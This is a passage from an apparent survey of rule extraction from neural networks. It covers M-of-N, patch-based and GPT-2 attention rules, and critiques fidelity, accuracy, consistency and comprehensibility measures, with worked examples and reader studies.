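NeSyFOLD leaves the convolutional layers unexplained. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure how well M-of-N rules can describe every layer. For each unit, they choose thresholds that turn its activation and each of its inputs into yes/no values. They then sort the inputs by the size of their weights and try every rule of the form "at least M of the N strongest". With n inputs, this means testing about n² rules. Unlike MofN, the method doesn't require weights that fall into groups.

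The chosen rule has the lowest loss, where

loss = error + β · complexity.

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity depends on the rule's length when written without M-of-N conditions. For an M-of-N rule, this length is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. Odense and d'Avila Garcez divide the logarithm of this length by the logarithm of the greatest length possible for that number of inputs, so complexity runs from 0 to 1. The user sets β, the weight given to complexity.

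They give three rules for a unit that reads a patch of 25 pixels in a picture of clothing:

| Rule | Error | Length | Complexity | Loss, β = 0 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 2.5% | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 4.3% | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| One condition | 13% | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its other results suggest the percent signs are a mistake. The longest rule is the best choice when complexity is not penalized, the middle-length rule at β = 0.1, and the single-condition rule at β = 1. Repeating this for many values of β shows how much accuracy shorter rules lose at each layer.

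The main networks were tiny MNIST digit classifiers with two convolutional layers of 16 and 8 filters, a layer of 128 units and a final softmax layer, which turns scores into class probabilities. Only the softmax layer had rules that were both short and accurate. With β = 0.1, their complexity fell from 0.7 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. Some rules used just three of the 128 units. For the 128-unit layer, even the most complex rules left a sizeable error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think many of this layer's inputs are individually too weak to be included in a rule but together strong enough to change the result.

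Each softmax output unit stands for one of ten digits and should be off for about nine images in ten, so a rule that always gives "off" would already be about 90% accurate. The softmax figures are therefore less impressive than they look, though 98.7% is still a large improvement on 90%.

Not all softmax layers have short rules. A third network was first trained to reconstruct its input images and only then given a softmax layer. No rule of any complexity described that layer accurately. The paper does not settle why, but the training is a plausible explanation. When a network is trained from the start to classify, its last hidden layer has to separate the classes, so a few units can be enough to identify a digit. Training units to reconstruct images does not require them to separate the classes.

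The rules also avoid some of the network's mistakes. Of 1,000 images altered to fool the MNIST network, the rules correctly classified 376, while the network misclassified all 1,000.

### Rules about patches of an image

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, extract rules about image patches rather than named filters. They cut each image into overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels and train a small network to guess the class from one patch and its position. A second network, built around VGG16, then classifies the image from its pixels and all the patch guesses. The rules contain conditions such as "this patch looks like part of a 0 with a probability of at least 68%", sometimes along with conditions on single pixels.

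The program builds one rule for each training image, at each step adding the condition that most improves agreement with the network. It then keeps the rules that cover the most images until the kept rules cover the whole training set. The three tasks were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and FER2013 (faces, reduced to happy or not happy).

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FER2013 |
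|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 28,709 |
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Terms per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Training images covered per rule | 473 | 6 | 23 |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2% | 24% | 16% |
| Fidelity | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| Network accuracy | 99.6% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Rule accuracy | 98.8% | 72.8% | 86.2% |

The number of rules grows with the variety of the images. Digits and faces are usually centred and of similar size, whereas a cat can appear in any pose, at any size and anywhere in the image. CIFAR-10 needs almost one rule for every two training images, which is close to a lookup table. Boutay and colleagues also require every rule to agree perfectly with the network on the training set, which makes the rules narrower.

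The fidelity figures count every uncovered image as agreement. Without those images, fidelity on CIFAR-10 is about 69%. All results come from a single run. The method also needs a specially built network, so it can't explain an existing one.

Single rules can still be informative. One rule for 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like a 9 and a patch at the bottom, where 9 and 8 differ, not to look like an 8. But another neural network determines whether a patch looks like a 9, and the rules don't explain that network. The patches also have to be large enough to be recognisable. On FER2013, smaller patches gave only rules about single pixels.

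### Rules for attention in GPT-2

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers let each position collect information from earlier ones, and each layer contains several attention heads that do this separately. Each head gives every earlier token a score that depends on the current token. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs a weighted sum.

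Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. They use sparse autoencoders, as in XNNTab, to turn the activations before and after each head into features. A rule then describes which input features switch an output feature on or off. There are three types:

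- **Skip-gram rules.** A feature switches on at one token if another appeared earlier. One feature is active at "then" when the text contains an earlier "If".
- **Absence rules.** A feature stays off if a distracting token is present. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, unless they contain "twitter".
- **Counting rules.** A feature depends on how often something occurs. One becomes more active as the word "games" is repeated.

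Absence rules arise because the weights add up to 1. Suppose the token "://" has a score of 2 and contributes 1 to the feature, while five other tokens have a score of 0 and contribute nothing. The weights are proportional to e^score, so "://" gets 7.4/12.4 of the total and the feature's value is 0.60. Adding "twitter", with a score of 3 and a contribution of −0.1, lowers the value to 0.17 because "twitter" gets most of the weight.

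With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 earlier-token features that contribute most, pair each with the 100 current-token features that attend to it most, and rank the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features well, but the fit gets worse in later layers. Distractors are common even in the first layer. The paper reports them for over a quarter of features there in one place and over a third in another. When the researchers inserted distracting tokens into texts, the features became less active, as the rules predict.

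The test of fit was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that don't activate it at all, with few near misses that could show a rule was too broad.

Someone who looked only at the texts that most activate the web-address feature would name it "web address" and miss the exception for "twitter", which the absence rules capture. Naming an image filter from its ten strongest images would also miss any such exception.

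These rules are a long way from a logic program for a language model. They cover attention but not the feed-forward layers, and the output features still have no names. A rule can therefore predict when feature 94 of a head will be active but not what the model will write. Friedman and colleagues don't test whether the rules could replace any part of the model. The model is also small, with about 124 million parameters, while GPT-3, released a year later, has 175 billion.

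## How rule extractors are compared, and what the measures miss

Most experiments on rule extraction report accuracy, fidelity, and the number and length of the rules. These measures go back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), which also introduced the division into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic methods. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) still described the survey's quality criteria as the prevailing framework.

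### The 1995 scheme and its extension

The scheme describes an extractor along six dimensions, which Duch summarises in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*:

- expressive power, meaning the form of the rules (IF-THEN, M-of-N, fuzzy and so on)
- the quality of the rules
- translucency, meaning how far the method analyses single units rather than the network as a whole
- algorithmic complexity, meaning how much computation the method needs
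- portability, meaning whether it works on ordinary networks or needs a special training procedure
- the treatment of linguistic variables, words such as "big" and "small" that fuzzy rules use instead of thresholds

One scheme judges extracted rules by their accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. As Zhou explains, it measures comprehensibility by the number of rules and of terms in each rule. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples the same way.

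Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the scheme to other kinds of network and other forms of explanation. The extension matters most for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their hidden activations back in at each step. Extractors for these networks often produce a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. Because each state describes the whole hidden layer, these extractors neither build their answer from rules for single units nor treat the network as a black box. The extended scheme therefore adds a fourth category, "compositional".

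### Labels that don't match what a method needs

Later authors apply the translucency labels differently. RX, a 1990s extractor, prunes a network and groups the activations of its hidden units. Zhou calls it decompositional, while Hailesilassie's *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it eclectic. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also call MofN eclectic, although it works on weights.

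All three papers call validity interval analysis pedagogical, which is odd. Its rules go straight from inputs to outputs, but it proves them by passing intervals through the weights of every layer. DeepRED is classed as decompositional, even though it extracts rules without examining any weights. A more useful comparison lists what each method requires from its user.

| Method | Usual label | Weights | Hidden activations | Answers to new inputs |
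|---|---|---|---|---|
| MofN | decompositional or eclectic | yes | yes | no |
| Validity interval analysis | pedagogical | yes | no | no |
| DeepRED, REM-D, ECLAIRE | decompositional | no | yes | no |
| TREPAN | pedagogical | no | no | yes |
| PedC5.0 | pedagogical | no | no | no |

An auditor who can only send queries to a company's model could use TREPAN or PedC5.0 but not validity interval analysis, although all three are classed as pedagogical. Hailesilassie recommends pedagogical methods for deep networks because the number of hidden layers doesn't affect them. That is true of TREPAN and PedC5.0, but validity interval analysis has to process every layer.

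### What a fidelity figure leaves open

Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test examples in a two-class task, and the extracted rules agree with it on 90. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The rules' accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 80%, if all ten disagreements fall on examples the network got right, to 100%, if they fall on the ten it got wrong.

| Disagreements where the network is right | Disagreements where the network is wrong | Accuracy of the rules | Network mistakes repeated |
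|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80% | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0 of 10 |

In general, let a be the network's accuracy, f the fidelity, and d the share of all examples on which the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it. The rules lose 1 − f − d of the network's correct answers and gain d, so

accuracy of the rules = a + f − 1 + 2d.

On a two-class task, if the network has accuracy a and the rules have fidelity f, the rules' accuracy can range from |a + f − 1| to 1 − |a − f|. If a paper reports all three figures, a reader can solve for d, the share of examples that the network gets wrong and the rules get right. The rules repeat a share 1 − d/(1 − a) of the network's mistakes, which is about 60% for ECLAIRE on MAGIC. The calculation fails with three or more classes, because the network and the rules can then disagree and both be wrong.

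All three rule sets in the table have a fidelity of 90%, but only the least accurate one would help someone find the network's mistakes. MofN's rules for splice junctions, for example, had 93% fidelity overall but only 31% on the cases the network got wrong.

### When one class dominates

Accuracy and fidelity both become less informative when nearly all examples belong to one class. In MB-HIST, the task of telling two breast cancer subtypes apart, 91.3% of patients have the more common one, IDC. The table shows the results of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, with the simplest possible classifier added for comparison.

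| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always IDC | 91.3% | 50% | unknown |
| Network | 91.2% | 88.4% | |
| C5.0 on the true labels | 89.7% | 63.5% | |
| REM-D | 89.4% | 74.5% | 89.4% |
| DeepRED* | 88.9% | 73.6% | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 88.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| PedC5.0 | 87.9% | 72.5% | 89.3% |

Every extracted rule set is less accurate than a program that ignores the patient's genes. The network is also slightly less accurate than that program, although it has the highest AUC. C5.0 trained on the true labels has the highest accuracy of any rule set but the lowest AUC.

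Fidelity doesn't separate the four extractors, and it may not separate them from the program that always answers "IDC". That program's fidelity is the share of patients whom the network labels IDC. With accuracies of 91.3% and 91.2%, the bounds above put this share between 82.5% and 99.9%, so the program could agree with the network more often than any of the extracted rule sets does. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take ECLAIRE's higher AUC as a sign of higher fidelity, but they computed that AUC against the true subtypes, not the network's answers.

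Correcting for chance agreement would help. Suppose the network and the rules each label 90% of patients as IDC. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of patients. A fidelity of 89.4% then covers only 41% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.894 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.41.

This ratio is Cohen's kappa. Reporting fidelity separately for each class the network predicts would serve the same purpose and be easier to interpret.

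### Agreement beyond the test set

If the rules and the network agree on all of 1,000 test examples, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. The test does not show how often they disagree on inputs drawn in some other way.

A rule can have 100% fidelity and still use a different feature from the network. Suppose a bank's past applicants had an income above 40 exactly when they had savings above 10. If a network approves everyone with an income above 40, and an extractor returns the rule IF savings > 10 THEN approve, the two agree on any test set drawn from the bank's records. But the network would approve a new applicant with a high income and no savings, while the rule would reject them. CGXplain's alignment score is meant to catch such differences in the features used.

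Extracted rules and the original network can disagree often on unusual inputs. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, the rules correctly classified 376 of 1,000 altered digit images and the network none, so fidelity was at most 62.4%.

Wurm avoids the word "fidelity" because other papers often use it to mean agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

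One way to check for the right reasons is to train a model on a rule the experimenters already know. *Pando* (2026) does this with language models that make decisions about tabular data. The experimenters generate a random decision tree that depends on at most four fields, fine-tune a model to follow it, and test whether interpretability methods identify what determines the model's answers. They claim to know which fields matter, but not that the model stores its policy as a tree. Such a test would expose the savings rule if the test inputs also broke the link between income and savings.

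### Accuracy and fidelity can conflict

Zhou noticed that an extractor he had built with two colleagues gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one configuration, and the reverse with another. It was unclear which configuration a user should prefer.

He considers a single new test example that the network gets wrong. The rules can't match both the network's answer and the true answer, so they lose either fidelity or accuracy. At 100% fidelity, the rules are exactly as accurate as the network. If extracted rules are more accurate than the network, improving their fidelity can therefore make them less accurate.

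Zhou concludes that the field had confused two purposes. "Rule extraction using neural networks" uses the network as a tool for finding an accurate and readable model, and for this purpose he would drop fidelity as a measure and keep accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. "Rule extraction for neural networks" aims to show how a trained network works. Here he would drop accuracy, because rules more accurate than the network "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

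Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong, so the conflict is small for very accurate networks. On the ER task in the ECLAIRE experiments, the network was wrong on about 2% of patients, so rules that corrected every mistake and otherwise matched the network would still have had about 98% fidelity. Most of the disagreements on that task are errors by the rules, and fixing them would raise both fidelity and accuracy.

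Accuracy is still worth reporting when the purpose is to explain a network, because without it a reader of a two-class experiment can't calculate how many of the network's mistakes the rules repeat. Zhou's point is better taken as a reason to state the purpose before deciding which figure should be high.

A rule can predict well enough to replace a model and still be an unreliable account of how the model ranks cases. A recent experiment shows this, although it starts from a formula instead of a network. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) train a classifier that multiplies the features together, each raised to a fitted power. They then simplify it to a "directional rule", which keeps only whether each of the most important features raises or lowers the risk. On credit-card default data, the rule detected defaults as well as the full formula did (0.381 against 0.380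 on a score suited to rare classes). But the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.74, which means that, leaving ties aside, they put about 13% of all pairs of customers in opposite order.

### Consistency

Few experiments on extractors for deep networks measure consistency in the 1995 sense. The ECLAIRE paper reports how much accuracy, fidelity and the number of rules vary between five folds. It doesn't report whether the five rule sets would classify the same patient alike, although two rule sets with identical scores can disagree about many individuals.

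Rule sets are perfectly consistent if they classify every example the same way, even if their rules are worded differently. The stability that the CGXplain paper tests, by contrast, depends on the wording.

A low score for agreement between rule sets also needs care, because the disagreement may come from the networks. Suppose two networks trained on the same data disagree on 4% of examples, and each rule set disagrees with its own network on 6%. The two rule sets can then disagree with each other on up to 4 + 6 + 6 = 16%. The 16% alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from training and how much from extraction.

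### Counting rules and terms

Counts of rules and terms are easy to compare only when the rules have the same form. For example, the condition "A, B and C all hold, or D, E and F all hold" can be written as two rules with six terms in total. A decision tree for the same condition that starts by testing A, B and C has to repeat the tests for D, E and F on each of the three branches where one of the first conditions fails, so it contains twelve tests. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) states more generally that a tree of depth L never needs more than 2^(L−1) rules of L terms, but a rule set with L terms per rule may need a deeper tree.

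The complexity score in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* puts M-of-N rules on the same scale as plain rules, but the scale depends on the number of inputs. The simple rule "at least 1 of {x1, x2}" gets the maximum score of 1 when there are two inputs, while "at least 3 of 4" scored 0.14 for a unit with 25. The score therefore works for comparing rules for the same unit, but not for comparing units with different numbers of inputs.

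Even a perfect count would measure only length. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they know what the terms mean and whether they can use the rules correctly.

### Experiments with readers

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify either mushrooms or wines from six attributes. As an explanation of the network, some participants were given a decision tree, some a list of weights to multiply by the attribute values, and some a mixture of both. The classes were called "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowledge of mushrooms or wine wouldn't help. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on the screen and some without, and received feedback after each one.

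People predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see the tree. From memory, they scored 63.9% on both, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters had fixed the tree's fidelity at 90%, so anyone who followed it without error would have scored 90%. More than half of the wrong predictions therefore came from people misreading or ignoring the tree.

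These trees had a depth of only two or three. Depth had no significant effect, but this range is too narrow to show that length doesn't matter. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, whereas ECLAIRE needed 396 rules for MAGIC. The participants were also a favourable sample, because the experimenters had excluded another 300 people who failed a short test on how to read the screen and the explanations.

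The comparison with weights gave mixed results. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation did better with the tree than with weights (78.7% against 65.6%). For wine, people working from memory did better after learning from weights than from the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, because the wine attributes have roughly linear effects and the mushroom attributes don't.

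In a second task, participants had to flip the network's answer by changing one attribute. On the wine data, those who had learned from trees succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned from weights. On the mushroom data, there was no significant difference. Neither result showed the advantage that supporters of rules often cite, that a threshold tells people exactly what to change.

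Lumadjeng and colleagues surveyed 36 people to compare several ways of presenting one model. They showed a shortened formula, the directional rule, a scorecard that gives points for each condition, and a tally that counts conditions. Their tally for loan defaults is an M-of-N rule, since it flags a borrower when at least 6 of 7 conditions hold. The scorecard resembles the weighted rules that MofN sometimes leaves unsimplified.

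Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly stated how a given condition affected the prediction, whichever form people saw. That question was too easy to separate the forms, but the ratings did. People found all three rule-like forms easier to understand than the formula. They disagreed about which form they would use in practice:

| Preferred form | 14 finance and risk professionals | 20 AI researchers |
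|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Shortened formula | 14% | 10% |

The participants didn't know how well each form predicted. On the loan data, the formula scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, the scorecard 0.329 and the tally 0.300, while random guessing would score about 0.10. The AI researchers mostly chose the lowest-scoring forms. Part of the drop in score comes from the crude thresholds, which Lumadjeng and colleagues set at each feature's median without tuning, so it isn't evidence against M-of-N rules in general. But the result does show that people's preferences don't indicate whether a rule still predicts well.

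Other studies measure trust or satisfaction. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations for forecasts about business processes. Rules didn't significantly change participants' agreement or confidence in their decisions, though they balanced satisfaction and simplicity well. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the forecast, improved performance more but satisfied people less. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people predict the moves of a decision tree in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and then rate their trust in it. The tree is meant to explain a trained game-playing agent, but the experimenters chose it partly because it plays better than the agent. People can therefore predict the tree correctly without understanding the agent.

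Earlier work doesn't settle which form is best. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in 2011, and Lumadjeng and colleagues cite them as finding that both form and complexity can affect people's accuracy, speed and confidence. Bin Rawshan and colleagues list later studies that favour rules and others that favour weights. These experiments fall well short of showing that one extractor's output is "more comprehensible" because it has 30 rules instead of 48. The claim is easier to defend when an extractor reduces thousands of rules to a handful, since nobody can read thousands of rules in full.

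### Why short exact rules can be hard to find

Some limits apply to every extractor. According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and that learning rules directly from data is too. No known method solves every NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula such as

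(a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR b).

A network that computes this formula is easy to build, with one hidden unit for each bracket and an output unit that is on when all the hidden units are on. Only one input switches the output on, so with "no" as the default, the smallest exact rule set is IF a AND b THEN yes. With a fourth bracket, (NOT a OR NOT b), no input satisfies the formula, so the output is always off and the smallest exact rule set is empty.

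A program that always found the smallest exact rule set would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, by determining whether any such formula can be satisfied. The number of combinations to check grows from four with two variables to about 10³⁰ with a hundred. Wurm's proof that checking a given rule is co-NP-complete uses a version of this construction with ReLU units.

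ECLAIRE's polynomial running time doesn't contradict these results, because ECLAIRE guarantees neither exact rules nor the smallest rule set. The results also concern the worst case, and rules may be easier to extract from the networks people train. But the results mean that access to a trained network doesn't remove the difficulty of finding short rules.

### Why some functions have no short rules

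Some functions have no short flat rule set. The clearest example is parity, which is "yes" when an odd number of inputs are on, and the proof is short.

If a rule for "yes" leaves out one of the n inputs, flipping that input in a combination that satisfies the rule's premise leaves the premise satisfied. But the flip changes the number of inputs that are on from odd to even or the reverse, so the rule is wrong for one of the two combinations. An exact rule must therefore mention all n inputs, which means it covers only one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations have an odd number of inputs on, so the rule set needs at least 2^(n−1) rules. For eight inputs, that minimum is 128, the number DeepRED extracted.

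Approximation doesn't help much either. With 20 inputs, the default answer "no" is right half the time. Adding 1,000 correct rules, each with 20 terms, raises accuracy from 50% to 50.1%.

The bound depends on the form of the rules. M-of-N conditions allow a rule such as IF at least 1 AND NOT at least 2 of the inputs are true THEN yes, with another rule for 3 and 4, and so on. A logic program can combine the inputs in pairs, using three rules for each pair.

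| Form of the rules | n inputs (n even) | 8 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rules with plain terms | 2^(n−1) | 128 | 524,288 |
| Flat rules with M-of-N conditions | n/2 | 4 | 10 |
| Logic program with intermediate facts | 3(n − 1) | 21 | 57 |

Parity is an extreme case, and few real datasets resemble it. But it shows that a long rule set doesn't always mean the extractor did poorly, and that comparing rule counts partly measures how well each form of rule suits the problem.

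### Should one train a readable model instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions people should train interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that an explanation that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, while any other explanation would be wrong for some people, who couldn't tell that it was wrong for them. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features.

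Experiments on tabular data give her argument considerable support. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that C5.0 trained on the true labels was more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules on three of six tasks, including Letters (63.1% against 55.7%). CGXplain's rule learner did nearly as well without a network as with one on every task except XOR. Direct learning is therefore worth trying first when the rules will be deployed.

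Rudin's advice doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a network that somebody else built and will keep using. Imperfect rules may be better than none for that auditor, provided they come with an accurate account of where they fail. Rudin's objection also doesn't apply when the rules replace the network, because the rules are then the interpretable model and the network was only a step in training them. That step is worthwhile if it improves the rules, and in the ECLAIRE experiments it improved them by three percentage points on MB-ER and MAGIC.

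Interpretable models can also be unreadable. The loan formula that Lumadjeng and colleagues trained is fully visible, but it multiplies 42 features together. Cutting it to about seven features reduces predictive performance almost imperceptibly, but the short formula ranks roughly 8% of pairs of borrowers in the opposite order from the full formula, again ignoring ties. If a bank scored applicants with the full formula and showed them the short one, it would face the same fidelity problem as someone explaining a network. The bank could avoid this by using the short formula for its decisions as well.

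Finally, the claim about accuracy concerns data with meaningful features. For images and text, a neural network usually has to supply those features.

### What a fair comparison should report

A useful comparison would first state whether the rules should replace the network or explain it. It would then run every extractor on the same trained networks and report:

- the accuracy of the network, of the rules, and of always naming the largest class, along with the fidelity of that constant answer
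- fidelity for each class, and the share of the network's mistakes that the rules repeat
- fidelity on held-out examples and on inputs that break the usual links between features
- results for the same rule learner trained on the true labels, and for at least one strong black-box extractor
- how many settings the experimenters tried for each method, with the final choice made without the test examples
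- the size of each rule set as written and in a common form
- how often rule sets from retrained networks agree with each other, next to how often the networks agree
- running time, memory and the number of failed runs

At least one task should have a known rule behind it, so that experimenters can check whether an extractor finds the right features. To support claims about comprehensibility, experimenters should have readers work with the rule sets an extractor produces, because a study with eight-leaf trees can't show whether anyone can use 396 rules.
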